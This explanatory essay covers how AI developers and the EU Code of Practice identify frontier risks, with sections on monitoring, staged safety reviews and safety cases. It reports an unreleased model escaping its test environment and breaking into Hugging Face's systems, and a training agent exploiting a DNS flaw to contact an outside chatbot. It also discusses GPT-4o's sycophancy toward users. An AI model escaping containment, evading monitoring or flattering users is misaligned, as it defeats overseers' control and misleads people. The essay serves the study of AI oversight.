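### The EU Code combines a list with a search

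The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also identify other large-scale risks from their model and list them under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They consider the model's capabilities and tendencies, how people will use it, and what is known about similar models. They then decide which risks are "systemic", roughly meaning that they could do serious damage across the EU, and develop scenarios for how each could happen. Their testing must also include some open-ended tests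 for unexpected behaviour.

This resembles the combined what-if and checklist method in chemical plants. The Code's examples of risks to consider include harm to public mental health, which might lead a team to think about a chatbot that encourages delusions. But the team would still have to decide whether the harm was systemic. A developer could judge that sycophancy affected too few people too mildly to qualify, and would then have no further duty to assess it.

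The two parts also differ in how easily the authorities can enforce them. Officials can see when a developer's test results for cyberattacks are missing, but if the developer reports that it searched for other risks and found none, they have to judge whether the search was good enough. The signatory has to send the EU's AI Office a report on its findings, which officials can at least question.

### What developers commit to look for

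Most developers promise far less open search than the Code requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria for risk identification cover how companies classify known risks, look for unknown ones, and work out how a risk could lead to harm.

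The median score for risk identification among the 12 companies was 16%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of them had made on each criterion would have scored 47%. Most companies scored close to zero on finding previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focused on predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattacks and set out no process for detecting others.

Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI's expert testers, for example, examined GPT-4o without a fixed list and noticed a problem. A company can therefore search more widely than its framework promises, but outsiders cannot hold it to searches it never promised, and it can drop them without telling anybody. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger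 AI risk management, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the model framework behind the criteria. Someone who expected less of a young industry would give higher marks, though strict criteria would not easily explain a score near zero for finding unknown risks.

### Ways to look beyond the list

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the risk identification methods available in April 2026. One is to use published catalogues of AI harms as prompts. Some catalogues cover AI in general and others cover one setting, such as chatbots or mental health. Another method is to write a profile for each important use of a model, describing who will use it and under what conditions. A third is to think like an attacker and list ways to misuse the model. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not list misuse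 scenarios systematically, and the methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on the instructions and tools people give it.

A list of misuses would not have helped with the GPT-4o update, because the users were doing nothing wrong. A profile of people seeking personal advice would have had a better chance of revealing the risk, because the team could have asked what such people would want to hear and what might happen if they heard it. A pre-mortem could also have helped if it had assumed that users loved the update and that it had harmed some of them.

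Khlaaf (2023), a safety engineer, points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that catalogues of harms list possible harms but do not explain how to find them in a particular system. Khlaaf argues that developers should first define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, as makers of self-driving cars do. A car company might specify motorways in daylight, and analysts could then look for hazards within those limits and ask what happens if the car leaves them. Khlaaf argues that without such limits, the risks of a general-purpose model are impossible to evaluate because it has too many uses.

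HAZOP also depends on a stated design intent, but people do not keep to a chatbot's intended uses. OpenAI did not set out to make GPT-4o a personal adviser, and a profile written at its launch in 2024 could easily have left out that use. Developers would have to keep comparing the profiles with how people use the models.

A developer can also bring in people who did not write its risk list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessors are more likely to find unlisted hazards if they can choose some of their own questions.

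### Reviews at each stage

Some hazards appear before a model is released. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had included cyberattacks on its risk list since 2023, but it was not monitoring the model because, Constantin reports, it had underestimated the model's capabilities. Like Optima Belle, OpenAI had considered the right hazard but misjudged how close it was.

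In November OpenAI set out stricter arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into three stages, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises them.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
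| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and company code | The model's own good behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public uses it | The model's own good behaviour, automatic filters and investigations afterwards |

The second stage gives OpenAI a chance to find hazards that its tests do not cover, because staff use the model for ordinary work. Before release, reviewers look again at the warnings that monitoring produced during this period. This stage should be good at revealing a model that sends confidential files to the wrong place. It might have been less useful for GPT-4o, because an engineer using a test model to write code has little reason to ask it about personal matters such as a divorce. The volunteers that OpenAI promised in 2025 would be more likely to ask such questions.

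Monitoring can also detect an event whose cause nobody foresaw. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training found a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The designers had overlooked this route, but the monitoring system checked for any contact with the internet and detected the activity within 15 minutes. A person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. Miller and Lakhani recommend a similar approach to severe accidents at chemical plants.

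OpenAI also wants to require safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that some European chemical plants already submit to regulators. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because each new level of capability brings complications that aviation and nuclear power do not face.

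A safety case for the GPT-4o update might have started from the claim that the model would not encourage users to harm themselves or others. It would then have divided this into narrower claims, for example that the model refuses dangerous requests and that it disagrees with users when they are wrong. OpenAI had evidence for the first of these narrower claims but no release test for the second. A safety case would have made that gap visible, whereas a model can pass a checklist that omits a necessary test.

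A team that builds its safety case from the existing risk list, with one argument for each item, will leave out any risk the list leaves out. If the team starts from a broad claim about users instead, reviewers have a better opportunity to ask what else could make that claim false.

### Short lists and open search

Short lists have advantages. Testing for a severe risk takes specialists and computing power, and safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in adds about 20% to the computing needed. A company that tried to treat a hundred concerns this seriously would either release very little or, more probably, stop taking them seriously. A named risk with a threshold also lets outsiders compare a company's actions with its promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own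 framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. It would be even harder to prove that a company had broken an open-ended promise to look for other risks.

The possibility of a fine may also encourage companies to promise less. Requiring every risk to be measurable delays the inclusion of those that are hardest to measure, which are not necessarily the least dangerous.

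Judging severity by the worst single event can also be misleading when a product has so many users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the April update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a fault led to grave injury for, hypothetically, one in 100,000 of them, 5,000 people would be injured. That is as many as in some of the catastrophes the Preparedness Framework was written to prevent, but the injuries would be spread across millions of private conversations. Nobody has shown that the update injured people on this scale.

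There is less evidence for open search than these objections might suggest. In the GPT-4o case, people without a list noticed a fault that the formal tests had missed, but they could not name it and failed to stop it. This is only one case, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If testers object to half of all updates, managers can learn very little from their objections.

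A developer can use both approaches. Fixed tests and thresholds suit the few risks where a single failure could be catastrophic. For other risks, a developer could let testers delay a release for a few days without having to prove that something is wrong, and use the time to find out what is bothering them. The delay would need a firm limit and a named person to make the final decision, or managers under pressure to release would ignore the delay.

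Developers could find out with fairly little effort whether acting on testers' concerns works. For every release, they could record each concern testers raised beforehand and each serious fault users found afterwards. After a few years, they would know what share of the faults testers had noticed and how many harmless updates the concerns had delayed.
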